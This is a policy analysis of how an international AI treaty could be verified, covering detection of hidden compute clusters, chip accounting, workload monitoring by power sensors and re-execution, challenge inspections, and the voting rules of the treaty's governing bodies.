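A determined state might hide a cluster somewhere that doesn't look like a data centre. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting 100,000 H100s under the sea is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions and with a large marine operation that other states might notice. Once the site was running, thermal images would probably reveal it only in very shallow or calm water, though underwater microphones might pick up the noise. A disused mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Inspectors should probably worry more about sites like these than about underwater ones.

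Building underground doesn't guarantee secrecy. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, but the American, British and French governments exposed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. Governments might have less time to find an undeclared data centre, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in about four months.

### Electricity

Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of 10,000 or more chips, and don't rely on it for smaller ones. Even a steady 10 MW load doesn't prove that a site is running AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and chemical plants also use power around the clock.

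*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) argues that grid data could expose much smaller clusters, at least private ones in the United States. Sixteen H100s and their cooling use about as much electricity as 20 American households, day and night. Most businesses close at night, so a cluster with its own meter would stand out.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites using 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its local lines with the readings on customers' meters and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

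An offender could instead put the chips behind the meter of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips this way. If inspectors visit a random fraction $f$ of them and the offender uses $n$ sites, the chance of finding at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

The table shows how many visits a year would give a 95% chance of finding a site within two years. Parshall's estimates stop at $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the last row uses the same method for MIRI's limit.

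| Size of secret run | Sites with 16 H100s each | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Random visits could therefore catch a large run spread over many small sites. For the $10^{26}$ run, inspectors would have an even chance of finding a site after five or six months, when a two-year run would be about a quarter complete. But random visits could not realistically enforce MIRI's own limit.

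Keeping a large run in one place wouldn't help the offender much. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would need about 20,000 H100s for two years, using 32 MW. Parshall finds only about fifty American industrial sites that could draw that much power unnoticed, and inspectors could visit them all. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

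These figures assume that a visit always finds any cluster on the site. If inspectors missed half the clusters at the sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that the grid data haven't been falsified and that the offender doesn't generate electricity off the grid. Neither assumption is safe when a government is hiding its own project, so the estimates are little evidence of whether the United States would catch China, or China the United States.

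How good detection needs to be depends on what the offender hopes to gain. In a simple model that Parshall borrows from the theory of inspections, a rational offender cheats if:

$$P(\text{caught}) < \frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain} + \text{penalty}}$$

A 95% chance of being caught deters anyone who values success at less than 19 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might value success more than that.

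### Counting the missing chips

Inspectors can also start from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this because operators can spread chips among existing buildings that satellites and power meters may not flag. The sum is simple:

$$\text{unexplained} = \text{produced} - \text{declared} - \text{scrapped}$$

Suppose that factory records show 40 million H100-equivalents, about the size of today's stock. States declare 38.6 million, and owners can prove that they scrapped one million. That leaves 400,000 unexplained, or 1% of the total. Some of those chips may have gone into a secret programme. Others may have been smuggled, or broken and thrown away without a record. Some would be legal, since nobody has to declare a cluster of 16 or fewer chips. Fifty thousand laboratories with one eight-chip server each would account for the gap.

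A small percentage error in the world total would be enough to conceal a dangerous cluster.

| Error in a total of 40 million | H100-equivalents | Time to reach MIRI's limit | Time for a run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 42 minutes | 15 days |
| 0.25% | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 0.025% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 0.0025% | 1,000 | 12 days | 16 years |

Public estimates are much less accurate than this. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, and they use that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggling adds more uncertainty, because Epoch AI's range for chips smuggled into China is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for thirteen clusters of 100,000.

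Governments could do better because they can compel companies to hand over their records. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly through customer records from NVIDIA and TSMC. That would still leave 600,000 of the 40 million chips unaccounted for.

Sales records are most reliable for the first buyer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes smugglers who buy through shell companies and relabel servers as tea or toys. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, but those records may lead only to a company that no longer exists.

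Inspectors could check whether all chips are accounted for by drawing serial numbers at random from the factory's list and asking to see each chip. If a state had hidden 0.25% of the world's chips, a sample of 1,200 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if another 1% had gone missing for innocent reasons, the sample would also include about twelve of those, and each would need an explanation.

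Nuclear inspectors have dealt with unaccounted-for material for decades. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium, about 3% of the plant's total over 25 years and enough for some 25 bombs. It later reduced the gap to 59 kilograms by revising its estimates, and nobody found evidence of theft. Chips should be easier to account for, since inspectors can count them one by one. But it would still be normal for some to be unaccounted for, so inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

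### Money, messages and whistleblowers

Ten thousand H100s cost roughly $310 million at 2025 prices. A private company would struggle to hide that from its bank and its auditors, but a large state could hide it in a secret budget. American intelligence spending passed $100 billion in 2024, and 100,000 H100s would have cost about 3% of that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centres also need many specialised components besides chips, and that documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a hidden site.

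Intercepted messages might expose the people running a project, or the data passing between its sites. A cluster in one building doesn't need to send training data anywhere. One spread across several sites does, but its traffic might look ordinary. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that almost no building except a data centre has a connection as fast as the treaty's 25-gigabit threshold, so a connection that fast to a warehouse would be a clue. However, Parshall finds that an offender could manage with one gigabit per second. The $10^{26}$ run would need 131 sites at that speed, compared with 124 if the connections were perfect.

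Under Article X, the parties monitor one another with national technical means, which include satellites and intercepts. They promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or use "deliberate concealment measures" against it. Scher and colleagues borrowed the ban on interference from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The ban on concealment needs more work because companies routinely encrypt their data, which also stops other parties from reading what they intercept. The 1972 treaty dealt with a similar problem by saying that neither side had to change its existing construction practices.

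People who know about a secret cluster may be the best source of evidence, particularly when it is small or inside a military base. Parshall estimates that 131 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and electricians, internet providers and the hosts' staff might also notice. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting the cluster in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. A government could also make reports less likely by choosing people for their loyalty and telling each of them very little.

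Article X protects employees, suppliers, officials and researchers who report violations in good faith, along with relatives and associates who are at risk. It bans retaliation, voids confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and has states offer them asylum and safe travel. Scher and colleagues say that nuclear safeguards have no such protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, needed it. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Whistleblowers can also come forward too late. Israel had probably had the bomb for about two decades when Vanunu went to the newspaper.

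The draft includes no payments for informants. Scher and colleagues think rewards might encourage more people to come forward, but could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries.

A worse problem is that Article X requires the technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret Chinese cluster could reasonably fear that the report would be passed to the Chinese government. American intelligence agencies would have the same reason not to share what they knew about the site. The drafters should exempt whistleblower reports and intelligence from the sharing rule.

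### Challenge inspections

Confirming an undeclared cluster eventually requires inspecting the building. Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council decides by consensus whether to order it. If it does, the host state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accused and the accusing state must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

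As council members, the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. This is a serious flaw, because they are the two states most able to run a secret project and most likely to suspect each other. A veto would look suspicious, but a government could say it was protecting military secrets.

Scher and colleagues modelled the clause on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which handles this much better. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Convention is slower to give inspectors access, since the accused state can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

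Even with those rules, no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. Governments preferred to raise suspicions privately or use other procedures, such as the fact-finding mission in Syria. They may have feared retaliation, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Challenge inspections could easily go unused under an AI treaty too, unless states made them routine from the start.

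A state can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, partly because of American satellite images. North Korea kept the inspectors out and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the case as a precedent for using intelligence from member states.

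The 24-hour deadline would work well for a large cluster. To remove 10,000 H100s, an operator would have to move 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes past the observers, and the cooling equipment would still be there. The deadline is far too long for a small cluster, since two servers would fit in a van. An accused party that sits on the council would also hear about the request before the 24 hours began and before anyone was watching the gates.

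Twenty inspections a year might be enough to follow up good leads, but not to search at random. Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough electricity to mask the consumption of 2,048 chips. If a cluster were hidden at one of these sites, twenty random visits among them would have only a 2% or 3% chance of finding it.

The drafters could remove the veto by barring council members from voting on inspections of their own territory. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, but the limit of 20 would prevent it from harassing the other with constant inspections. The United States and China would each have to accept that the other could send inspectors to a military base on a day's notice. They might accept this if they could cover unrelated equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and inspectors could still check for AI chips underneath.

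## Checking what declared chips are used for

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to find out what it is computing. This is difficult because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, states accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every covered cluster. The technical body chooses the methods, which can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and declarations of each job, which inspectors can check by rerunning the job.

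Two reports from July 2025 assessed whether such checks could work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of checks, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One uses features of the chips, two use external devices (network taps and physical sensors), and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could start on the last three fairly soon. States could probably evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

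Those six layers are meant for rules on thousands of chips used for several months. Two thousand H100s could do about $10^{25}$ FLOP in two months, ten times MIRI's training limit. Enforcing the MIRI draft would therefore require detecting smaller training runs than the layers were designed to detect.

### Inspectors, cameras and seals

Human inspection is the most mature method. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors, while only three include re-running declared work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock would take about ten people per site, or 10,000 for 1,000 sites.

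AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors could enforce a slowdown without any new technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each frontier AI company, question its staff, and have read-only access to its messages, code and computing records. Most companies already keep such records, and AI agents could search them for anything a person should examine. The article compares these inspections to those in which American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases.

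This is probably the best way to start, but it is harder than the comparison suggests. An inspector can see a warhead, but has to work out what a chip is computing from records that the company's own software produced. Those records are good evidence when a government wants to catch a company breaking the rules, but much weaker when the government might help falsify them. The plan also focuses on frontier companies, while Article VII applies to any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

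The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supplements its inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. Seals show whether somebody has opened a container, and cameras show whether somebody has moved its contents. Both would work well for chips that are switched off. At a running cluster, they could show that nobody had added servers or rearranged cables, but not what the chips were doing.

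The START I treaty is a closer precedent for checking activity. The United States and the Soviet Union shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with playback equipment and the information needed to interpret the recordings. An AI developer could hand over its logs and the means to read them. But missiles sent their data by radio, so each side could record the signals itself and compare them with the other's recordings. A data centre doesn't broadcast such data, so inspectors need another way to check the logs.

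### Running the work again

Inspectors could check declared work by repeating some of it. The operator declares each job and keeps its inputs and outputs. Inspectors choose jobs at random and run them again on a computer they trust. The sample can be fairly small. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give an example in which one report in a thousand is false. Checking 3,200 reports would give a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many jobs the data centre had run.

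Checking a job by repeating it works only if the repeat gives the same result, and with AI models it often doesn't. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a model the same input 1,000 times, with random word choice turned off, and got 80 different outputs. This can happen because chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. In normal use, models also choose their words partly at random. *DiFR* uses a shared random seed to make those choices repeatable, so that honest re-runs nearly always agree.

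*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that repeated runs matched to the last bit if the operator recorded the model, the software versions, the type of chip, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips handled at once. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models that add numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the recorded items, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the extra record-keeping is negligible. An earlier way of making results consistent slowed models by about 20%.

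Cankaya, who works at MIRI, also wrote a program that reproduces the exact results of four types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors would not need the same chips as the operator. Most of its tests used parts of a small model, and it is still some way from a working inspection system. But exact matching would be a real advance, because an operator could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

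Training is harder to repeat, because a run can last weeks and each step depends on the one before. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model's parameters, while the developer keeps the training data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which declared run each came from. They would then repeat short stretches of training to check that one snapshot led to the next. A large run uses many chips, so even a small sample should include some of them.

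*OVIG* (2026) explains that a training run is still hard to repeat exactly when the software is optimised for speed. The paper's method compares the parameter adjustments and allows for small, honest differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides a run into blocks and repeats some of them inside protected hardware. Inspectors can check the blocks separately, so they could spread the work across many machines. Both are research methods. Any allowance for honest differences also gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat.

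Re-running can show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Network taps would help with this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes, which is a short code that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal it. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later pick one and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a computer repeats the job. Optical splitters let each side check what the device sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

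The device is still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. It would prevent the results of secret training from being removed through the monitored cables, but wouldn't directly prevent the training itself. This would seriously hinder a company that wanted to sell the model, but would matter less to a government willing to expel the inspectors once the model was finished. Inspectors therefore also need to detect training while it is happening.

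### Measuring power

Training has a recognisable rhythm. Chips compute together, pause to exchange updates and start again, about once a second in a large run. Inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times. Inspectors can measure this rhythm from outside the chip with their own sensor.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, a more recent chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training. The detection rate stayed at 99% or higher for three of them. For the fourth, it fell to between 48% and 88%, but an extra test raised it to at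 least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector from recordings of permitted work alone and had it flag anything that didn't match. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the recordings must contain only permitted work. When Kimpson mixed training into them, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the detector regularly.

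At the observed rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 separately monitored chips would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could reasonably ignore alarms that did not come from many chips at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip, running a very small model, so it is unclear how well this would work. An alarm also shows only that a chip did something undeclared. Kimpson suggests treating it like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but is not itself proof of a violation.

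A power meter on the whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. From five minutes of readings, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs. Its false alarm rate was 1%, or about three false alarms a day at each site. The most effective disguise they found escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs. In small-scale tests, training with that disguise took from roughly two to more than three times as much computing to reach the same result.

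These figures are encouraging for detecting large runs. In the simulation, the main run had 90% of the site's peak computing power. Under the MIRI draft, a forbidden run could be much smaller, since 1,000 H100s can reach the limit in 12 days. At a site with 100,000 chips, that run would use 1% of them, and a meter on the whole building would be unlikely to detect it. Inspectors would need meters on individual racks.

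Electricity use can also limit how much undeclared work a site could have done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on NVIDIA A100 chips. With power readings alone, the hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of the machine's declared capacity, so the readings ruled out very little. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format.) The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work and impose several other restrictions. If the same percentage applied to 100,000 H100s at half precision, the hidden capacity could reach MIRI's training limit in about two days:

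$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.059 \times 100{,}000 \times (9.9 \times 10^{14})} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds}$$

A run the size of Grok 4's would take 2.7 years. Power accounting could therefore be quite useful to a treaty with a high training limit, but it could not enforce MIRI's limit by itself.

### Limits and logs in the hardware

Article VII also lets the technical body restrict what chips can do. It may slow the links between chips, cap the chips' speed or limit the number formats they use. Slow links would hinder training much more than inference, and an inspector can check a cable more easily than software. But slow links do little to stop training inside a single modern rack.

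On-chip mechanisms could be more precise. A chip might keep a secure log of its work, or run only with a valid licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that these mechanisms would give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but also finds severe security problems, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. The owner also holds the chip and may have years to look for a flaw.

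Chips already report their power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of GPU, without slowing the chips down. However, the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so inspectors could not rely on them if a state were determined to cheat. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the secure monitoring firmware needed to make the readings reliable does not yet exist.

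Scher and colleagues expect robust mechanisms to take two to five years to develop and another one or two to retrofit to existing chips. States may get simpler tools sooner. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine checks the United States could introduce in about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They say these checks could also help monitor international agreements, although a treaty would have to deal with governments as well as smugglers and dishonest customers.

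| Method | Evidence by late 2026 | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors, cameras and seals | Decades of use in nuclear safeguards | Available now, but untested on AI at this scale |
| Re-running inference | Exact matches on several types of NVIDIA chip | Works in experiments; needs a trusted computer |
| Replaying training from snapshots | Methods that tolerate small differences | Research stage |
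| Network taps | A detailed design | A few months' work for a demonstration device |
| Power sensor on each chip | All 188 hidden episodes caught | Tested on one chip at a time |
| Power meter on a whole site | At least 96% of undisguised training caught | Tested in simulation |
| Secure on-chip mechanisms | Accurate readings, but not yet secure ones | Two to five years, plus retrofitting |

### When inference is the problem

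Most of these methods assume that inspectors can allow inference and look for training. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but inference can take up most of its computing, so a power sensor could classify most of the chips in such a run as doing permitted work.

Exact re-running would help inspectors detect reinforcement learning on a cluster that is supposed to run one approved model. The model's parameters should never change, but reinforcement learning changes them repeatedly, so a re-run with the approved parameters would soon give different results. This check wouldn't show whether somebody later used the outputs as training data. Inspectors would also need to know where large quantities of output went, especially if they never reached a customer.

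AI research is harder to monitor, because a model can help design its successor without any change to its own parameters. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" for their inference to substantially advance superintelligence. That made monitoring easier, since inspectors could mostly let old models run.

The assumption no longer looks safe. METR has tentatively attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, though Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. A treaty signed now would leave these models in use, along with any the companies had not yet released. Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring would become harder the longer states waited, and might become impossible.

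*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using automatic classifiers to look for forbidden research in users' prompts and in models' outputs and tool use. Many AI companies already monitor conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. AI research is harder to recognise, because a programmer fixing a medical model may ask the same questions as one building a general model. Even an accurate classifier would also raise many false alarms. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce 250,000 false alarms a day from that service alone.

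Concentrating on the largest users would be more practical. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors examine the jobs using the most computing, monitor how much computing companies allocate to internal inference, and limit how long AI agents can work without supervision. Inspectors could also stop agents from starting training runs. These measures would miss a small group of agents thinking about algorithms, but inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the agents' experiments. The rules would also burden legitimate work, since agents doing drug discovery or mathematics can run for a long time.

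### Company secrets and military computers

Inspectors with full access could steal almost anything, including the parameters of a company's best model. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues propose that operators send their records to a data centre that both states have verified, which would check them using computations designed to keep the data private. Inspectors would learn only whether the records passed. Each state would have to be confident that the other had not tampered with the equipment. Harack and colleagues think such a system is possible within a few years, even under pessimistic assumptions about the technology and politics.

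AI Frontiers argues that this much secrecy is unnecessary because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign governments can bribe them or break into company networks. This is a fair argument about training methods. A stolen method would also be less useful during the treaty because nobody could legally use it for a large run, though it would become valuable again if the ban ended. The argument is much weaker for patients' records or private conversations, which belong to people who never agreed to share them with a foreign government.

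Military computers are even more sensitive. Article VII allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. This may be politically unavoidable, but it is risky because a government planning a secret project would probably choose a military site, where the treaty would depend most on monitoring technology that isn't ready. Scher and colleagues also admit that different rules for different sites might seem unfair.

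Power sensors could be a reasonable compromise for machines that don't run AI. They reveal less than logs, and Gargiulo and Kulp's detector can usually tell non-AI work from training. Restricting which number formats the chips can use might also help. Physics simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers, and an H100 is about 15 times slower with 64-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. A supercomputer limited to 64-bit work could still simulate nuclear weapons but would be poor at training AI. The restriction would have to be very hard to remove, which again requires secure hardware. Neither measure would help with a military cluster that does run AI, because the other state would want to know what the AI was doing.

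### Chips that nobody can verify

The MIRI draft's power-off rule applies whenever the technical body decides that its methods cannot provide "sufficient assurance". This gives owners a strong reason to cooperate with new sensors, but it could also be very expensive. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states couldn't yet verify these rules at all, so applying the power-off rule strictly would mean switching off most of the world's AI chips on the treaty's first day.

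Scher and colleagues expect that continuous on-site monitoring could allow chips to keep running until the technology matures, but the draft doesn't set a standard for judging whether such monitoring would be sufficient. The IAEA has such a standard for nuclear material. For plutonium that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, its inspectors aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about a month.

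An equivalent standard for AI might be to detect a forbidden run before it finishes. A site with 1,000 H100s would take about 12 days to reach MIRI's limit, which may give inspectors enough time to read logs, question staff and repeat some of the work. A site with 100,000 would take less than three hours. Only automatic sensors could reliably work that fast, and nobody has yet shown that they can on a real cluster of that size. Until somebody does, a strict reading of Article VII would require the largest clusters to stay off or be split into smaller groups with slow links between them. Many smaller sites could stay on with resident inspectors.

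## Who joins, who decides, and what the United States and China would accept

The technical body would decide which clusters may keep running and how much training is legal, so it matters who oversees it. MIRI's two texts differ greatly on this.

### Two governing bodies

Under the September 2025 text, every country that joins has one vote in a Conference of the Parties, which sets overall policy and elects ten of the Executive Council's 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five seats but have no veto. The Council needs a two-thirds vote to appoint or dismiss the Director-General and to exempt activities from the training limits. It decides nearly everything else by simple majority.

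The November text drops the conference and reduces the Council to the United States and China.

| Decision | September 2025 text | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limit | A majority of the Council | The technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes it |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | A majority of the Council | The United States and China together |
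| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds of the Council | The United States and China together |
| Amending the treaty | Every party, or no objection within 90 days if the Council recommends the change | The United States and China together |
| Paying for the staff | All parties, on a scale based on the UN's | The United States and China |

Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because fewer governments have to agree, which matters a lot when every member has a veto. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, a council of two will approve it 81% of the time, but a council of 15 will approve it only 21% of the time.

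But the September council doesn't need unanimity. It tries for 24 hours to reach consensus on a new limit and then votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. The larger council could therefore change the limit faster than the smaller one, which might never agree.

The September council could also change the limit against the wishes of both the United States and China, or order an inspection of an American military base. Neither country seems likely to accept this without conditions. Both have accepted something similar under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them no veto over challenge inspections, but the American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

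Scher and colleagues compare their two-member council to the IAEA board, which oversees nuclear safeguards, but the two bodies are a poor match. The IAEA's board has 35 members and usually decides by majority. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Iran could have blocked the report if it had held a veto. The United States and China could tolerate majority voting on the board partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require them to open their own weapons programmes to inspectors, but an AI treaty would have to cover their AI programmes above all.

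Consensus can also stop an institution from working at all. Members of the World Trade Organization appoint its appeal judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments until the appeals court lost its quorum in December 2019. The Director-General of the AI body would serve a four-year term, and the November text has no rule for choosing a successor if the two governments can't agree. The drafters could at least let the sitting Director-General stay on until the governments agree.

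### Who can change the limits, and how fast

Both texts let the Director-General immediately change the training limits, the size at which a cluster is covered or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it for longer.

If a researcher published a method that cut the computing needed for training by a factor of seven, about as much as the transformer did, the Director-General could lower the training limit the same day, from $10^{24}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Under the September text, a majority could then make the new limit permanent. Under the November text, either the United States or China could let it lapse, and the limit would return to $10^{24}$ on day 31 even though everyone would still have the new method. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could then complete a run at the old limit by day 43.

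The wording needs repair because neither text prevents the Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change every 30 days, which would make the Council's approval meaningless. The November text also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but it is unclear whether the veto applies during the 30 days. If it does, an emergency change might last only a few hours.

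Scher and colleagues see an advantage in requiring consensus, because neither government could relax the rules alone under short-term pressure. But neither could tighten them alone, and a fixed limit weakens as training methods improve, so deadlock favours whichever country wants looser rules. If efficiency triples every year, two years of deadlock would have the same effect as raising the limit ninefold.

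One remedy would be a limit that falls automatically each year unless the United States and China both vote to stop it. Another would be a voting rule like the one in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already controls by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. An AI treaty could let its parties tighten the limit if most of them agreed, including the United States or China, but loosen it only if both of those countries agreed.

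### What other countries would object to

Under the November text, the United States and China could amend the treaty without the consent of any other party. A French data centre company could be bound by new rules that France had opposed. France could recommend a different amendment, but the Council would not have to adopt it. France's only other option would be to leave, which takes twelve months and means giving up its covered clusters. The US Senate, which must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, might also object to amendments that were not submitted to it.

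The United States and China could also each veto a challenge inspection on their own territory, but France could not. The Netherlands would have to let the same two governments decide where ASML sells its machines, and South Korea would have to open its memory factories to inspectors without a vote on the rules those inspectors enforce. Both countries control something the treaty can't work without, so they could probably bargain for seats on the Council. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with leverage may join it, but they leave the question to negotiators. Each additional veto would make deadlock more likely.

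The September text has the opposite weakness, because any single party, even one with hardly any AI chips, could block an amendment by objecting within 90 days of the Council recommending it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also hard to amend, and its parties have never done so.

The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that two rival powers can write the first draft but should expect other countries to change it. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts with no expiry date and no article on nuclear disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons objected. The final version had an initial term of 25 years, and its Article VI committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. India still refused to join, and Indian officials have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". India could make a similar complaint about a treaty that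 stopped its companies from training large models while American and Chinese companies kept the ones they already had.

### What countries would get for joining

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises countries access to peaceful nuclear technology (Article IV) in return for giving up the bomb, and 191 states have joined. MIRI's preamble copies this bargain by promising to preserve access to the benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and the use of AI infrastructure, and they think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly every other state. If those benefits were not enough, governments could add economic pressure.

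The MIRI draft offers members less than its preamble suggests, because no article obliges anyone to supply chips or models. A country that joins may own large numbers of AI chips and can buy them with a presumption of approval, but it has to pay for them. Under Article XIII, parties do not gain access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. A poor country that joined would give up its right to build advanced AI and still be unable to afford the chips it was allowed to buy.

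A more generous offer would not cost much. Giving 150 countries 1,000 H100-equivalents each would use less than 0.4% of today's stock and cost about $4.7 billion at 2025 prices. Each country could run existing models for its hospitals and schools, but would need 16 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's on these chips, so the gift would add little risk until training methods improved.

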